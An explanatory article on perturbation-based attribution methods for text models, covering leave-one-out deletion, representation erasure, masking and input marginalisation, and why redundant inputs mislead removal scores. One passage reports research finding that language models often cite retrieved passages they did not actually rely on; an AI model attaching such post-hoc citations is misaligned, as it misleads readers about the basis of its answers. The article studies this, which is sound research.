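# Perturbation-based attribution in language processing, and why it fails when inputs are redundant

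## Removing text to find out what a prediction rests on

Perturbation-based attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributes to a machine-learning model's output. An investigator removes part of the input, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Suppose a program that sorts film reviews gives one review a 95 per cent chance of being positive, but only 40 per cent without the word "superb". The drop suggests that the prediction rested largely on that word. Repeating the test for each of the other words gives every word an attribution score, a number that estimates its contribution.

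*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified this reasoning with John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. The paper found 26 existing explanation methods that rely on it, including several of the most popular. A well-known early version for text is representation erasure, which Li, Monroe and Jurafsky introduced in 2016. Since then, inputs have grown into long prompts full of documents, and outputs into whole paragraphs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *context attribution* for scoring the parts of a language model's prompt by their effect on what it generated. The paper used these scores to check a model's statements and to find passages that an attacker had planted in the prompt. However, long prompts often contain repeated information, and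 comparing the output with and without a passage can mislead if another part of the prompt has the same effect.

### From text to a single number

A text classifier assigns a probability to each of a few labels. A language model does much the same for every token in its vocabulary, giving each a probability of coming next. Tokens are the words or fragments of words into which the model splits text, and GPT-5's vocabulary has about 200,000 of them. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which is eight tokens long. The most likely next token is "No", with a log-probability of about −1.02, or a probability of roughly 36 per cent.

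Attribution needs one such number to watch. With a classifier it is usually the probability of the predicted label, or the logarithm of that probability. With a language model it can be the log-probability of a single token, but people mostly want to explain a whole answer. The model generates an answer one token at a time, each conditional on the tokens before it, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, uses that sum, as Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, divide it by the length of the answer:

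score(x) = (1/ℓ) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_ℓ | x, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt, possibly with parts missing, and y₁ to y_ℓ are the ℓ tokens of the original answer. When the answer is a single token, the predicted label, the formula reduces to the log-probability that researchers already used for classifiers. Much of what they learned about removing words from classifier inputs therefore also applies to language models.

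The answer in the formula stays fixed. After removing some text, the investigator feeds the model the altered prompt together with the old answer and measures how probable that answer has become, so the model doesn't need to write a new one. This takes one forward pass, meaning one run of the model on one input, which is the basic unit of compute for all these methods.

The arithmetic requires access to the model's probabilities. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that models available only through a company's own interface typically do not provide them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues get around this with what they call scalarizers, functions that turn text into a number. One scalarizer measures how similar the model's answer to the altered prompt is to its original answer, for instance by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.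 In their tests, some of these text-only scores produced explanations close to those from log-probabilities, though how close depended on the model and the task. A cruder option is to check only whether the model's top choice changes. Mindful Modeler warns that this gives much rougher explanations, since it misses any shift too small to change the top choice.

### Four choices

Covert and colleagues describe every removal method by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarizes the influence of each feature. Their typical feature is something like a patient's age, which is already a separate entry in a table. Text doesn't come divided into features, so someone must first choose how to divide it, which adds a fourth choice before the other three.

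A *unit* is a piece of input that gets one score, such as a token, word, sentence, passage or reasoning step. Tokens are easy to use but often a poor choice. Miglani and colleagues point out that a tokenizer may split "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and that changing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast, FL" can produce a city name that no real Florida address would contain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues work mainly with sentences. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* divides a prompt into instruction lines, the user's question and chunks of retrieved text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues change the unit partway through, scoring sentences first and then splitting a few of them into phrases or words.

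The size of the unit can change the result as well as its level of detail. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes and found that the scores singled out the main subject only when the squares were large. There is no obvious reason why text would be different. Investigators often score only the documents in a prompt and leave the question and the template's fixed wording in place, so these parts may not belong to any unit.

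*Removal* is any operation that takes a unit's content away from the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens. Others replace the unit with a mask symbol or different words. Miglani and colleagues recommend a substitute that fits the sentence, such as Seattle for Palm Coast, so that the model still receives natural text. But a substitution measures the effect of having Palm Coast there instead of Seattle, which is slightly different from the effect a deletion measures.

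The investigator also has to choose the *output score*, the single number described above. Miglani and colleagues took a prompt about a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast and measured how each detail affected the hobbies that might follow. The name "Dave" scored about +0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking, meaning that it made golfing more likely and cooking less likely. A score for "Dave" therefore has to be reported with the output it is for. In a long answer, an investigator may care about only one claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score just the tokens of that claim, given the prompt and the part of the answer that precedes it.

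The choices of units, removal method and output score together define a function. Let N be the set of all units. For any subset S of N, the *value function* v(S) is the model's score for the output under explanation when only the units in S are present. v(N) is the score on the untouched input, and v(∅) is the score with every unit removed. Notation for this function varies. Covert and colleagues write u(S) for the general case, while *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses a measurement function that takes a list of which tokens are switched off. Once the three choices are fixed, the function's values contain everything that removals can reveal about a prediction.

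A text with d units has 2^d of those values, one for each subset, because each unit is either in or out. One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a question about the weather in Antarctica, comes with a context of 98 sentences, which makes about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets. Running the model on all of them is impractical, and nobody could take in the results.

The remaining choice is therefore the *rule* that turns values of v into one attribution score per unit. Single-unit deletion uses only v(N) and the values with exactly one unit missing, so it needs d extra forward passes. Other rules, including SHAP and ContextCite, use many subsets. Two rules can give the same unit different scores from the same v, even with no measurement error, because they summarize the values differently. This accounts for a good part of the disagreement between attribution methods.

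Other methods score inputs without removing them. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) contrasts removal with gradient-based methods, which calculate how sharply the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each input. Another approach takes its scores from attention weights, which the model uses to mix information from different tokens. Gradients take little compute, usually one forward and one backward pass for all units together, but Ancona and colleagues caution that the scores are hard to relate to any actual change in the output, whereas removal measures such a change directly.

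### What caused an answer and what supports it

Many systems now answer questions by retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, and the language model writes an answer from them, often with citations. A cited passage can support a claim without being its source, or be its source without supporting it, though readers will naturally take a citation to mean both. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the terms now used for this distinction. *Corroborative* attribution identifies sources that support a statement, while *contributive* attribution identifies sources that caused the model to produce it.

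Corroboration is a relation between two texts. If a model answers that the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across, an astronomy page with that figure supports the answer no matter which model wrote it. Contribution, by contrast, depends on the model, and Worledge and colleagues defined it for training documents by comparing the model with one that never trained on the document in question. In an appendix, they proposed a counterpart for prompts, which compares the output with what it would have been if the source had not been in the prompt. An investigator can test this by removing the source, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues set out to measure this kind of attribution.

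In their example of corroborative and contributive methods giving different results, a model misreads a fact in its prompt and generates a false statement. Nothing in the prompt supports the statement, so a corroborative method may return nothing, while a contributive method should point to the misread fact. The opposite case is more worrying for anyone who relies on citations, because a model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They found that up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model did not actually rely on the cited document. Checking whether the passage supports the claim will not expose the problem because, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) explain in *Cited but Unused*, a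 citation that the model selects after writing the answer agrees with it by construction.

Removal scores are a form of contributive attribution because they measure how much the prediction changes without a given passage. A passage with a low score may still be good evidence, since it can be true, relevant and in full agreement with the answer.

### The Harlow Bridge

With two or three units, one can list every value of v. Suppose the question is when the Harlow Bridge, an invented example, opened. The prompt contains some or all of these sentences, and each sentence is one unit.

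- **A:** Local people also call the Harlow Bridge the Iron Span.
- **B1:** The Iron Span opened in 1932.
- **B2:** The opening of the Iron Span took place in 1932.

Answering takes two steps. Sentence A links the Harlow Bridge to the Iron Span, and either B1 or B2 gives the date. Real questions often take more than one step too. HotpotQA, one of the datasets Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to test their method, consists of questions that require combining information from several documents.

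Assume that the model learned nothing about the bridge in training and that it answers "1932" only if the prompt contains A and at least one of B1 and B2. Removing text means deleting it, and the question always stays. The output score is 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, so readers can check every step by hand. Given B1 alone, a real model might well guess 1932 because it is the only year in the prompt, and a log-probability score would give that guess an intermediate value.

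With only A and B1 in the prompt, N = {A, B1} and there are four subsets:

| Units present (S) | What the prompt provides | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing about the bridge | 0 |
| A | the other name, no date | 0 |
| B1 | a date for the Iron Span, no link to the Harlow Bridge | 0 |
| A, B1 | the link and the date | 1 |

Now put B2 in as well. It is a *copy* of B1, a unit that states the same fact as another unit, whether word for word or in other words. As a source for the date it is every bit as good as B1, so a corroborative method has no reason to prefer one to the other. The number of subsets doubles to eight:

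| Units present (S) | What the prompt provides | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing about the bridge | 0 |
| A | the other name, no date | 0 |
| B1 | a date, no link | 0 |
| B2 | a date, no link | 0 |
| A, B1 | the link and the date | 1 |
| A, B2 | the link and the date | 1 |
| B1, B2 | the date twice, no link | 0 |
| A, B1, B2 | the link, and the date twice | 1 |

Each table can also be written as a formula, where a, b₁ and b₂ each equal 1 if the corresponding sentence is in the prompt and 0 if it is not. For the two-sentence prompt, v = a × b₁. For the three-sentence prompt, v = a × (b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂), where subtracting the product b₁b₂ keeps the date from counting twice when both copies are present. Only that product reflects the fact that B1 and B2 can substitute for each other. In practice, masking a fact may not change the answer if the input contains another copy, as *One Fact, Many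 Places* (2026) describes for questions about long documents.

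## Erasing one unit at a time

The simplest rule for turning values of v into attribution scores deletes one unit, measures the change and puts the unit back before deleting the next. The score of unit i is

score(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Most papers call this method leave-one-out or occlusion. An input with n units takes n + 1 forward passes, one for the whole input and one for each deletion. Of the rules that Covert and colleagues surveyed, only those that remove or add single units give an exact result with so few passes. A positive score means the output became less likely without the unit, and a negative score means it became more likely.

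In the two-sentence version of the Harlow Bridge prompt, v(N) is 1. Deleting A leaves a date with no link to the bridge, which is worth 0, so A scores 1 − 0 = 1. Deleting B1 leaves the link with no date, so B1 also scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output is worth only 1, so single-unit deletion scores are not shares of the output. The total is too high because both sentences are necessary. Deleting either one destroys the whole answer, so each sentence gets credit for the whole answer.

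Adding a single unit to an empty prompt gives the opposite result. The unit's score is v({i}) − v(∅), which is 0 for both A and B1 because neither sentence is useful alone. *PICASO* (2025) compared the two rules on MS MARCO, a collection of search questions with candidate passages, and found that deletion was better at identifying the relevant passage.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) provides some evidence on how often real prompts produce this kind of double counting. They added up the deletion scores of the sentences in each paragraph of HotpotQA prompts and compared the sum with the effect of deleting the whole paragraph. The correlation was 0.97, so the sums were a good guide to the joint effect. However, two HotpotQA sentences that depend on each other as A and B1 do will often be in different paragraphs, and this comparison would miss any double counting between them.

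### Forerunners

The idea predates its use on text. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) describes two general methods from 2008, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and one by Lemaire and colleagues. Both compared a classifier's prediction with its average prediction when a single feature took other values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko objected that this fails when features are redundant. For example, "1 OR 1" can still be evaluated as 1 when either value is hidden, so these methods would score both values as irrelevant.

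Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the output at each position. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian in one photograph, the probability of the correct label dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the classifier's top label became "tennis ball".

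### Representation erasure

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to language at three levels: the words of a text, the individual numbers in the vectors that represent those words, and the hidden units inside the network. Their score uses the loss, S = −log P(correct label), which is near 0 when the model is confident and right. For a part d and a set of examples, the importance of d is

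I(d) = average of [S(without d) − S(with d)] / S(with d)

The paper prints the difference with its terms in the opposite order, but its tables are consistent only with the order used here. In those tables, important words have positive scores, some above 100, and no score is below −1.

Dividing by the original loss greatly raises the scores of words in texts where the model already gave the correct label a high probability. Suppose that erasing "superb" lowers the probability of the correct label from 95 to 40 per cent. The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.92, for a score of about 17. A word whose erasure lowers the probability from 60 to 5 per cent, also a drop of 55 points, scores only about 5. A plain difference of log-probabilities would rank the two words in the opposite order, at 0.86 and 2.48.

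For the word-level experiments, Li and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 11,855 sentences from film reviews with labels from very negative to very positive. They trained three networks that read a sentence word by word and update an internal state as they go. One was a plain recurrent network (RNN). Another was an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the state keeps, and the third was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. They chose the right one of five labels for 45.3, 50.1 and 52.6 per cent of sentences respectively. These are some of the importance scores, averaged over the test examples that contain the word:

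| Erased word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.46 | 5.59 | 0.74 |
| worst | 7.74 | 4.70 | 0.97 |
| hated | 6.56 | 3.51 | 4.34 |
| disaster | 3.73 | 3.36 | 0.02 |
| love | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.00 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the bidirectional LSTM was the most sensitive to words of this kind and the plain RNN the least, presumably because gates help a network focus on them. "Hated" and "love" don't quite fit that order. The formula may also explain part of the gap, because a model that is more confident in its correct answers starts from smaller losses, so the same change in probability produces a larger score.

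Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. Because the score is based on the model's loss on the correct label, not on the label it chose, these words show what misled it. The bidirectional LSTM's most harmful word was "revelatory", in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence with a negative label. Its score of −0.90 means that erasing it removed 90 per cent of the loss. If the model had given the correct label a probability of 10 per cent, erasing the word would have raised it to about 79 per cent.

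Li and colleagues sorted such errors into a few patterns. In some, a sentiment word describes the plot rather than the film. In others, the context reverses the word's usual meaning, as in a positive review that urges readers to "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". The model also made mistakes on irony, on statements about what ought to have been enjoyable, and on sentences that concede a point before or after making the opposite one, like the sentence about Michelle Williams.

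### The fewest words that change a decision

Scores for single words say little about phrases, so Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's label. If e is the text and D the set of removed words, the task is to

minimize |D| subject to label(e without D) ≠ label(e)

Trying every combination of words to remove is infeasible for a review of ordinary length. The search instead uses a second model that goes through the text and decides whether to keep or remove each word. This model is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices. It receives a reward of 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of words removed, if the label changes and nothing if it doesn't, so smaller deletions receive larger rewards. A penalty for switching between keeping and removing within a sentence encourages it to remove whole phrases. The sentiment model under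 study stays fixed throughout.

Li and colleagues tried this on a collection of about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, averaging 120 words each, in which guests had rated the rooms, service, location and value separately. Guests who like one aspect of a hotel tend to like the others, so for each aspect the researchers picked the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the rest. In the sample reviews they printed, the search removed phrases about the relevant aspect. It had to delete more text for a bidirectional LSTM than for a memory network, which uses attention over words and sentences, and with the LSTM it sometimes deleted remarks about other aspects. The researchers took this as a sign that the memory network was the better model. But the search would also have to delete more text if a model drew on several overlapping complaints, and a handful of examples isn't enough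 to tell which explanation is right.

By removing words together, the search can find a group whose members matter only jointly. But it looks for the smallest group, so it can stop before it reaches the one of interest. In the three-sentence Harlow Bridge prompt, deleting A alone removes the answer, so a search for the fewest sentences would return A and never reach the pair B1 and B2, although deleting both also removes the answer.

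### Dimension 31

The paper's clearest sign of redundancy came from the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in networks of this kind. Another system learns these numbers from large collections of text. Li and colleagues used vectors of 50 numbers, or dimensions, from two such systems, word2vec and GloVe. They trained small networks to predict properties of a word, such as its part of speech, sentiment or frequency. Then they set one dimension at a time to 0 and measured how much the predictions worsened.

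With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated on almost every task. The researchers removed it from the vectors and trained the networks again, and now dimension 26 dominated. Only after they had removed both and retrained did the importance spread across most of the remaining dimensions. Performance barely moved, as these results on test data show:

| Dimensions available in training | Part of speech (accuracy) | Named entities (accuracy) | Sentiment (accuracy) | Word frequency (error) |
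|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 50 | 0.912 | 0.954 | 0.857 | 0.349 |
| all except 31 | 0.915 | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.355 |
| all except 31 and 26 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.860 | 0.413 |

Li and colleagues wrote that performance did not drop, which is right for the seven classification tasks. With both dimensions removed, no accuracy was more than 0.006 below its starting value. Sentiment accuracy dipped after the first removal, by about 17 words in a test set of 446, but recovered after the second. The error in predicting word frequency, however, rose by 18 per cent. This makes sense because both dimensions track how common a word is, dimension 31 more closely than dimension 26. For the other tasks, the remaining dimensions evidently held enough information.

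Dimension 31 mattered a great deal to the original networks, but the tasks could be learned without it, and the scores from those networks didn't show this. The scores also depended on how the networks were trained. With dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them, dimensions 26 and 31 lost most of their influence except on word frequency.

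Hidden units behaved similarly. In the higher layers of the part-of-speech network, the scores were lower and more even. Li and colleagues inferred that the information had spread across many units and that the decision no longer depended on any single one.

### Deleting and retraining

The dimension 31 experiment combines two procedures that are easy to confuse. One sets the dimension to 0 in a trained network to measure how much that network relies on it. The other trains a new network without the dimension to measure how much worse a network does on the task when it never had the dimension. Covert and colleagues point out that in the second case, the predictions made with a feature missing do not come from the original model.

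Statisticians call the retraining version leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), where a covariate is an input variable. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as the change in prediction error from rerunning the whole fitting procedure without the variable. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, note that this score will be near 0 for a variable highly correlated with the others, because the model retrained without it predicts almost as well. In a simulation, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found that scores from retraining fell as two features became more correlated, whereas scores from shuffling a feature's values in a fixed model did not fall in this way.

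With a fixed model, erasure can therefore give a high score to something replaceable, as it did for dimension 31 in the original networks. Redundancy lowers the score only if the model can already use the substitute. A language model that loses B1 can use B2 with no change to its weights. So deleting text from a prompt can give a redundant sentence a low score, much as retraining can for a redundant feature.

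### Present-day use

Single-unit deletion is still a standard target and baseline, though the 2016 networks are obsolete. Liu and colleagues used it with models of about 70 billion parameters, taking v to be the log-probability of the original response. They treated the exact deletion scores as correct and judged faster methods by how well they recovered the units with unusually high scores. In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues also aimed to estimate the effect of deleting each unit, with fewer runs. An approximation that matches the deletion scores will also reproduce any errors deletion makes about copies.

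In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used deletion as one of two baselines for explaining the actions of AI agents, which work through long sequences of instructions, tool calls and results. They deleted whole steps, counting a tool call and its result as one step. Their benchmark has more than 1,300 annotated sequences.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) used deletion scores to separate what a model took from its prompt from what it had learned in training. It set negative scores to 0, turned the rest into shares of the total, and attributed a unit to the prompt only if its share was at least 1/k, where k is the number of units. It treated units with smaller shares as mainly the model's own knowledge. But a passage can also score near 0 because another passage repeats it, and this rule would then count information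 from the prompt as the model's own knowledge.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) applied the method to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It deleted single steps from solutions to mathematics problems and counted a step as critical if the answer depended on it. Across four models, at most 8.9 per cent of steps were critical, and in one case none were. For three of the models the proportion was lower on the harder of two problem sets, which the paper attributes to longer solutions, where any one step matters less. It concluded that more than 90 per cent of steps are individually dispensable. This applies only to removing steps one at a time, since two steps that establish the same result would each count as dispensable even if the answer required one of them.

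## What takes the place of the removed text

Computing v(S) means running the model with some units absent, but a neural network cannot run on a gap. Either the remaining text closes up or something fills the space. Take the sentence "A superb film from start to finish" and remove "superb":

| Removal method | What the model receives | What the method requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A film from start to finish | the ability to edit the input |
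| Mask or unknown-word symbol | A ▢ film from start to finish | a suitable symbol in the vocabulary |
| Zeroed embedding | A 0 film from start to finish, where 0 is a vector of zeros | access to the word vectors |
| Blocked attention | the original sentence, but with "superb" hidden from every position | access to the attention mechanism |
| Infilling | A great film…, A short film…, A dull film… | a second model to suggest words |

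Deletion works with any model, but it shifts every later word forward and can break the grammar. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead blocks attention to the removed tokens so that the others keep their positions and the text doesn't need to be tokenized again.

A mask symbol also preserves the length of the text, but a model treats it as missing information only if it was trained to. BERT, an older Google model, learned this by predicting masked words from the words on both sides. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) relies on similar training in a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked tokens at every position. Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it. The same paper points out that these models were never trained to treat a zero vector or a padding token, the filler that evens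 out text lengths, as an absence of information. Researchers use such substitutes anyway. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), for example, replaces words in a question with the padding token when it tests explanations of models that handle images and text.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Replacing a word can make an input *out of distribution*, or unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's output may then reveal little about the missing word. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability of a positive label from 0.979 to 0.890, so the comma appears to matter. They attribute the drop to the unfamiliar input, since networks tend to be less confident on such inputs. The error can also consistently favour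 one label. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical-image model that leaned towards "healthy" when masks covered unimportant regions, even with a tumour still visible.

Critics often complain that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that this distinction does not apply to a single trained model, because the replacement changed the input and that changed the output. A model familiar with such inputs would be a different model. They object instead that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs it partly reflects accidents of training.

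They imagine a BERT classifier that labels the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves just a mask symbol, which never appeared during fine-tuning. Suppose one fine-tuning run gives that symbol a 30 per cent chance of being positive and another gives it 70 per cent. If both runs give "superb" 95 per cent, its attribution score is 65 points in the first and 25 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

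To compare the removal methods, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, with ten random seeds each. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Masks and blocked attention reduced accuracy least. On film reviews, zeroed vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than masks did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention did. Infilling was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it produces the most natural text. But accuracy is a doubtful measure of naturalness here, since a fluent replacement can reverse the meaning of a review, and a changed label is then correct.

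Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs. They added a second version of each training example with 50 to 95 per cent of its tokens missing. This made the models up to 22.9 points more robust and nearly erased the differences between removal methods, but it lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points. The remedy suits a small classifier whose developer plans ahead, but someone who wants to explain a finished language model usually can't retrain it.

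For generative models the order of the methods changes. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. One had extra training on film reviews, and the other was the general instruction-following version. They replaced 10 to 50 per cent of the tokens in each review, choosing the ones that an attribution method had ranked highest. An altered text counted as out of distribution if the model found it less probable than 99 per cent of the original reviews. The ranges below cover three attribution methods and, in the last row, three editor models trained to fill in masked words:

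| Replacement | Out of distribution, review-trained model | Out of distribution, general model |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (deletion) | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| unknown-word symbol | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| mask symbol | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| blocked attention | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| words from an editor model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The review-trained model no longer seems sensitive to odd text, which fits earlier findings that such training makes models less sensitive to style. For the general model, symbols scored worst. The test probably penalises them too heavily, since a symbol that almost never occurs makes any text improbable, whether or not it affects the answer. Even so, the results count against the claim in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) that masking "green" in "He is a green hand" introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts.

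The length of the text matters too. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations of language models by deleting words and, separately, by replacing them with retrieved text. On short texts, deletion tended to give the explanations higher win rates than replacement, by up to 44 percentage points. On long film reviews, replacement gave higher win rates for most models. For Llama-3.2, the win rate was 91.8 per cent with replacement and 71.3 per cent with deletion. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that deleting most of a long review leaves badly degraded text.

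### Averaging over plausible words

Kim and colleagues proposed *input marginalisation*, which replaces a word with every word that could plausibly stand there and averages the results. BERT supplies the probabilities. If x₋ᵢ is the text without word i, V is BERT's vocabulary and y is the label, then

p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ over w in V of p(w | x₋ᵢ) × p(y | x₋ᵢ with w in position i)

The first factor is how likely BERT considers the word w in that position, and the second is the classifier's output with w there. The score compares this average with the original output on a log-odds scale:

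score(i) = log₂ odds(y | x) − log₂ odds(y | x₋ᵢ), where odds = p / (1 − p)

In the "great fun" example, replacing the comma with "not" lowers the probability of a positive label to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 there, so this replacement barely changes the average.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries. Kim and colleagues kept only the candidate replacements with a likelihood above 0.00001, which left 791 per word on average and barely changed the scores. A 20-word sentence still takes about 16,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 20 for deleting each word in turn.

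The test of input marginalisation used 700 film-review sentences. It replaced the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions, up to 20 per cent of the text, and tracked the probability of the label. Better scores should make this probability fall faster, giving a smaller area under the curve. The area was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.517 for the unknown-word symbol and 0.528 for the padding token. Input marginalisation also gave neutral words an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for padding. The comparison did not include plain deletion.

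### The comparison with plain deletion

Pham, Bui and colleagues reproduced these results in *Double Trouble* (2021) and also tested deletion without replacement. They trained BERT classifiers on three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), pairs of sentences that may agree or contradict each other (e-SNLI), and questions about paragraphs averaging 299 tokens (MultiRC). To save time, they used only BERT's ten most likely words for each gap, which led to the same conclusions as the full method.

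Two of their six metrics remove the highest-scoring words and measure the area under the probability curve. One deletes the words and the other replaces them with BERT's suggestions. Lower is better:

| Dataset and test | Input marginalisation | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, test uses BERT's words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |
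| e-SNLI, test uses BERT's words | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method wins when the test removes words the way the method does. Kim and colleagues used only the test with BERT's words, so their result is weak evidence of which scores are better. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods under identical perturbations, but the comparison is still unfair if one of the methods uses that perturbation itself.

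A similar doubt applies to *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025), which adds random noise to one word's vector at a time instead of removing the word. It keeps the noise just small enough that adding it to any one word doesn't change the model's top prediction, and scores each word by the drop in probability. The method beat nine others on three tasks and six language models. However, the tests blanked out random parts of word vectors in proportion to the scores, which is closer to adding noise than to deleting words.

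Pham and colleagues then used four metrics without this bias. Two of them delete or replace the top-scoring 10, 20 or 30 per cent of words in every film review, train a new classifier on the altered reviews and measure its accuracy. Lower accuracy is better because it indicates that the top-scoring words were useful. With 10 per cent deleted, accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent to 74.6 per cent using deletion scores and 76.2 per cent using input marginalisation, a statistically significant difference between the two methods. The other five comparisons showed no significant difference. Removing random words left accuracy at 85 per cent or more, so both methods found important words.

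The fifth metric compares high-scoring words with the ones people had highlighted as important. By the main measures of overlap, deletion agreed with people better than input marginalisation did on all three datasets. The difference was clearest on the long MultiRC texts, where deletion recovered 29 per cent of the highlighted words and input marginalisation 6 per cent. Agreement with people is weaker evidence, because a classifier may rely on words that no person would highlight.

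For the last metric, the researchers randomised the classifier's final layer, which should change the scores of any method that depends on what the classifier learned. On film reviews, 71 per cent of deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62 per cent for input marginalisation, and deletion scores also changed more in size. The ordering was the same for the sentence pairs. Across all four metrics, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than deletion.

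One reason is that deleting a single word does little harm. It lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on MultiRC. These small drops suggest that broken text is a modest problem for single words, although the scores could still be distorted, since the comma in "great fun" changed the probability by nine points without changing the label. Deleting about half the words, as a method called LIME does, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. In that case, filling the gaps with BERT's words improved the scores on film reviews in tests that retrain the classifier, but not in agreement with human highlights.

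The other reason is a flaw in the formula. BERT often guesses the original word, and putting a word back where it was changes nothing. Let q be BERT's probability for the original word, f the classifier's original output and r its average output over the other candidates. Then

f − [q × f + (1 − q) × r] = (1 − q) × (f − r)

If BERT gives the original word probability q, the effect of swapping that word is multiplied by 1 − q. BERT's top guess was the original word for 49 to 65 per cent of tokens, depending on the dataset, and its average probability in those cases was at least 0.81. At q = 0.81, the difference in probability can't exceed 0.19 for any classifier.

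One e-SNLI example pairs "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" with "A group of people prepare cars for racing". BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's attribution score is almost zero. The score stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues randomised the final layer three times. Leaving the original word out of the average wouldn't help, because the remaining candidates are so unlikely that they make the text unnatural again.

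### Predictable or dispensable

The result reveals two properties that are easy to confuse. A unit is *predictable* if a guesser can infer it from the surrounding text, and *dispensable* if the model produces the same output without it. Predictability depends on the text and the guesser, while dispensability depends on the model under study.

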